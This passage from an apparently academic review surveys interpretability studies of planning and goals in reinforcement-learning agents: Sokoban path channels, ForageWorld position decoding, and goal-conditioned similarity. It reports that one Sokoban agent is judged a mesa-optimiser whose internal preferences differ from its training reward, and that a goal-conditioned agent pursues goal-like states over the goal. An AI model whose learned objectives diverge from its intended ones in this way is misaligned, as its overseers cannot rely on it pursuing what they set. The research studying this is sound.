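Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another network of the same type in more detail. They found that individual channels hold future moves, so high activity at a square means the agent will push a box from there in the channel's direction. They classified 59 of the 96 channels as "path channels". They erased what selected channels carried over from the previous step, while still letting the network recompute their activity from its current input. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing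 the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

The researchers also edited channels to make the agent take a different next action, and compared the results with edits based on readouts:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels | 98.9% to 99.7% |
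| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement readout | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-movement readout | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the readouts' lower scores to their reliance on channels that merely correlate with the plan. A goal direction that an investigator takes from a readout could rely on such channels too, and a failed swap would then reflect a poor choice of direction. The highest scores in the table belong to channels that carry only the next action, which even a purely reactive agent would need, so an intervention that tests for goals has to measure where the agent ends up.

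The researchers could also follow the plan in the path channels as it formed. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activity that spreads back along a blocked route and allows another route to replace it. In one level, the researchers forced the activity at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route straight through it. When two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions, separate long-term channels stored the second move until the first was over.

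Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. They add that its internal preferences differ slightly from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the path activity doesn't represent a route's length. The agent tends to choose shorter routes only because their two ends meet sooner.

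### Predicting where a forager will be

The ForageWorld experiments decoded information from the agents' recurrent activity but did not intervene on that activity to test whether the agents used the information. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to find food and water and avoid predators in a 96-by-96 arena, where each agent could see only the 9-by-11 area around it. The agents explored in widening loops and later returned to food patches they had visited. A linear readout of the recurrent activity predicted an agent's position, relative to its starting point, better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead.

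It can be possible to predict where an agent will be, even far ahead, without the agent representing where it is trying to go. An agent near the edge of the arena can only stay there or move back towards the middle, so its current position gives some information about its future one, and its heading and habits give more. The researchers compared the readout's errors with the average distance an agent moved in the same time, which doesn't account for position, heading or habits. A better comparison would be a readout that received only the agent's current position, heading and recent path.

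An extra training objective also required the network to output the agent's position, and without that objective the linear readout of position fell to chance. Agents trained without it still moved in similar ways, so those movement patterns didn't depend on position information that a linear readout could recover. They performed worse in large arenas, which suggests that the information is useful there. But removing an objective changes the whole course of training, and the researchers did not alter the network activity of a trained agent to see whether its path changed.

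### When similarity to the goal guides the agent

In most networks, investigators can calculate the similarity of two activity patterns, but the network itself may not use it. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu et al., 2025) studies an algorithm in which this similarity affects the agent's actions. The agent receives a single goal state *g* and no reward. Its critic learns a representation ψ of each state, and a representation of each state-action pair that comes to resemble the representations of the states that usually follow. The actor chooses actions for which the state-action representation is similar to ψ(*g*).

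The researchers prove that, if the critic has learned this match exactly, the actor is in effect maximising

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\psi(s_t)\cdot\psi(g)\right]$$

This has the same form as value, with similarity to the goal in place of reward. All the representations have length 1, so their dot product is the cosine similarity that RSA could put in a table.

An agent that maximizes the discounted sum of its states' similarities to the goal can prefer states that resemble the goal to the goal itself. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 might choose between two routes of three states each. The first route reaches the goal, and its similarities of 0.2, 0.2 and 1 give a sum of 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.81 = 1.19. The second misses the goal, but its similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.08 = 1.79, so the agent would take the second route.

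Bastankhah and colleagues observed this kind of behaviour in simulated mazes. When they moved the starting point closer to the goal partway through training, the agent headed for the nearest region with high similarity, even if a shorter path led directly to the goal. They also gave a patch in one room the same representation as the goal. The agent then visited that room much more often, and frequently detoured through the patch on trips that reached the goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite representation, the agent avoided it and found other routes.

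The similarities normally help the agent explore. Before the agent has found the goal, training makes the states it visits less similar to the goal, which leads the agent to visit new ones. Once it has found the goal, the states along the successful route become more similar to it, and the agent learns to repeat that route.

Here, a table of similarities to the goal would help explain the agent's choices, because the actor's objective uses those similarities directly. An ordinary policy network's objective does not, and rescaling one of its units can change the similarities without changing its behaviour. The edits to the maze representations were also in place during training, so the agent could learn to compensate for them, which it could not do if a goal were swapped after training.

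### Why the conclusions differ

The sharpest disagreement is between the Craftax study, which found reflexes, and the Sokoban study by Taufeeque and colleagues, which found a learned planner in a different kind of agent. A Sokoban agent has to avoid mistakes it can't undo, and its network can lay out a route on an internal grid that matches the board. A Craftax agent can earn many of its rewards by responding to what is in front of it.

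The two studies also use "goal" in different senses, so their conclusions can both be correct. *Searching for Goals* looked for a part of the network that an experimenter could redirect to a new objective, while Taufeeque and colleagues looked for internal reasoning towards the objective the agent already had. The Sokoban agent might well fail the Craftax test, since neither Sokoban study made it pursue anything other than putting boxes on targets.

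Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues studied similar agents and agree that these agents plan. Calling the agent a mesa-optimiser is a stronger claim, because it implies that the path activity is a learned standard for judging routes. Whether that standard counts as a goal is largely a question of definition.

The ForageWorld agents differ from the Sokoban agents mainly in how researchers tested them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the ForageWorld agents' behaviour as planning-like based on their movements and the decoded positions. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning would also require evidence that the agents evaluate possible routes and that the decoded information affects their choices.

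The maze and Heist results conflict less than they seem to, because in both cases changing activity at particular places on an internal map redirected the agent. The Heist network may have used the same channels for different targets because it had several targets, or because it was smaller than the maze network.

None of the successful redirections involved a target that the agent had to remember. The cheese, the keys and the Sokoban targets were all in view, and the algorithm that Bastankhah and colleagues studied supplied the goal throughout. A ForageWorld agent returning to a distant food patch would make a better subject. The investigator could find squares that the agent crosses on trips to two different patches, both out of sight, and swap only the activity that distinguishes the trips. If the agent then went to the other patch from several squares, including some that required a new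 route, it would be using a remembered destination.
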